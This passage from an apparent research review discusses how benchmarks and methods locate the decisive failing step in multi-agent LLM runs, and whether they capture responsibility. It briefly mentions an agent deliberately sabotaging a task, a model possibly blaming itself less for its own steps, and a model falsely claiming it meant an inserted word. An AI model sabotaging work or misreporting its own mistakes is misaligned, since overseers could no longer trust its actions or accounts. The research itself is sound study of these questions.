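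Luo and colleagues improve accuracy by giving the model less to read. Their program works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that reappear. It gives the model the linked steps in detail and only a summary of the rest. GLM-5.3-Flash identified the correct step in 54.8% of the benchmark's shorter runs, which average about nine steps, and in 29.3% of those averaging about 52. The benchmark defines a decisive error as one whose correction would make the run succeed, but the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether correcting the chosen step would do so.

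Guo and colleagues reach the same step accuracy on Who&When without giving their method the correct answer to the task. The method first estimates which earlier messages each message depends on. It then checks whether each agent used its main sources faithfully, and separates agents that introduced an error from those that passed one on or repaired it. In the presidents example, misreading the program's output introduces an error, and the final answer passes it on. A model then reads the whole log with these findings and chooses a step, which need not be one that the checks flagged. Providing only the dependencies helped in some tests and slightly hurt in another. Adding the checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four groups of runs tested.

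The high scores on inserted errors need more caution. Duan and colleagues' method compares words and fragments of words, without using a language model to analyse the log. It still found 86.75% of the inserted errors after the researchers hid the task and masked the content words, which suggests that inserted errors have a recognisable style. The runs are also short, so choosing a step at random would be right 31% of the time, compared with 9% on TraceElephant. Guo and colleagues found a more direct clue in 636 of 811 runs from one system, where the inserted step was the only one that didn't match the system's own progress record. They removed that record before testing.

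TraceElephant records what each agent read as well as what it wrote, which comes close to recording the information states in Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition. When Chen and colleagues withheld the inputs and the description of the system, the step accuracy of their best method for reading logs fell from 30% to 17%. Rerunning the system to test suspected steps raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Early errors were especially hard to find. In one of the three systems, step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last third, where the consequences are easier to see.

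### Belief, intention and ability

These benchmarks give a method full credit for finding the marked step, regardless of what the agent knew, wanted or could have done. This is enough for a developer looking for something to repair, but not for judging responsibility in Beckers's sense.

Some of the methods consider part of the epistemic condition. Luo and colleagues have the model judge each action by the information available at that step, and Guo and colleagues check whether an agent treated something uncertain as an established fact. Both checks concern what an agent should have concluded from the information it had. They matter because a causal definition alone can implicate too many agents. Under Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition, the agent that copied "Quincy" into the final answer is a cause of the failure, since writing "Braintree" would have avoided it. That agent has an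 excuse only if it had no reason to doubt what it read. However, none of the methods estimates how likely the agent itself thought failure was, which is needed to determine its degree of blameworthiness.

The scoring does not depend on intention, so the correct label is the same whether an agent sabotages a task deliberately or makes the same change by accident. A test like Ward and colleagues' could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the agent would still have made the change if the task were certain to fail anyway.

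These methods only partly test whether an agent could have acted differently. Who&When takes the correct action as the alternative, even if the agent lacked the skill or tools to take it. TraceElephant considers whether the team could still have recovered, which doesn't show what any one agent could have done. Shah's method of repeating a decision comes closer, because it samples what the same model does in the same situation. But a model that fails a hundred times in a row might have succeeded with a different instruction.

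These benchmarks also don't test whether an agent can judge its *own* responsibility, because in each case a separate method is applied to the log after the failure. Researchers could test this by showing a model the log of a failed run in which it took part, once with its own steps labelled as its own and once with the names changed. If it blamed itself less when it knew which steps were its own, its judgement would be biased. The model's explanation of its mistake would be weaker evidence, since researchers have already got a model to claim that it meant to say a word they had inserted.

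A system meant to limit its responsibility needs to make this judgement before it acts. One could test whether an agent can do so by asking it, at each step, how likely the task is to fail under each of its options, and then running each option many times. The closer its estimates are to the observed failure rates, the more one could trust any degree of blameworthiness it calculated for itself.
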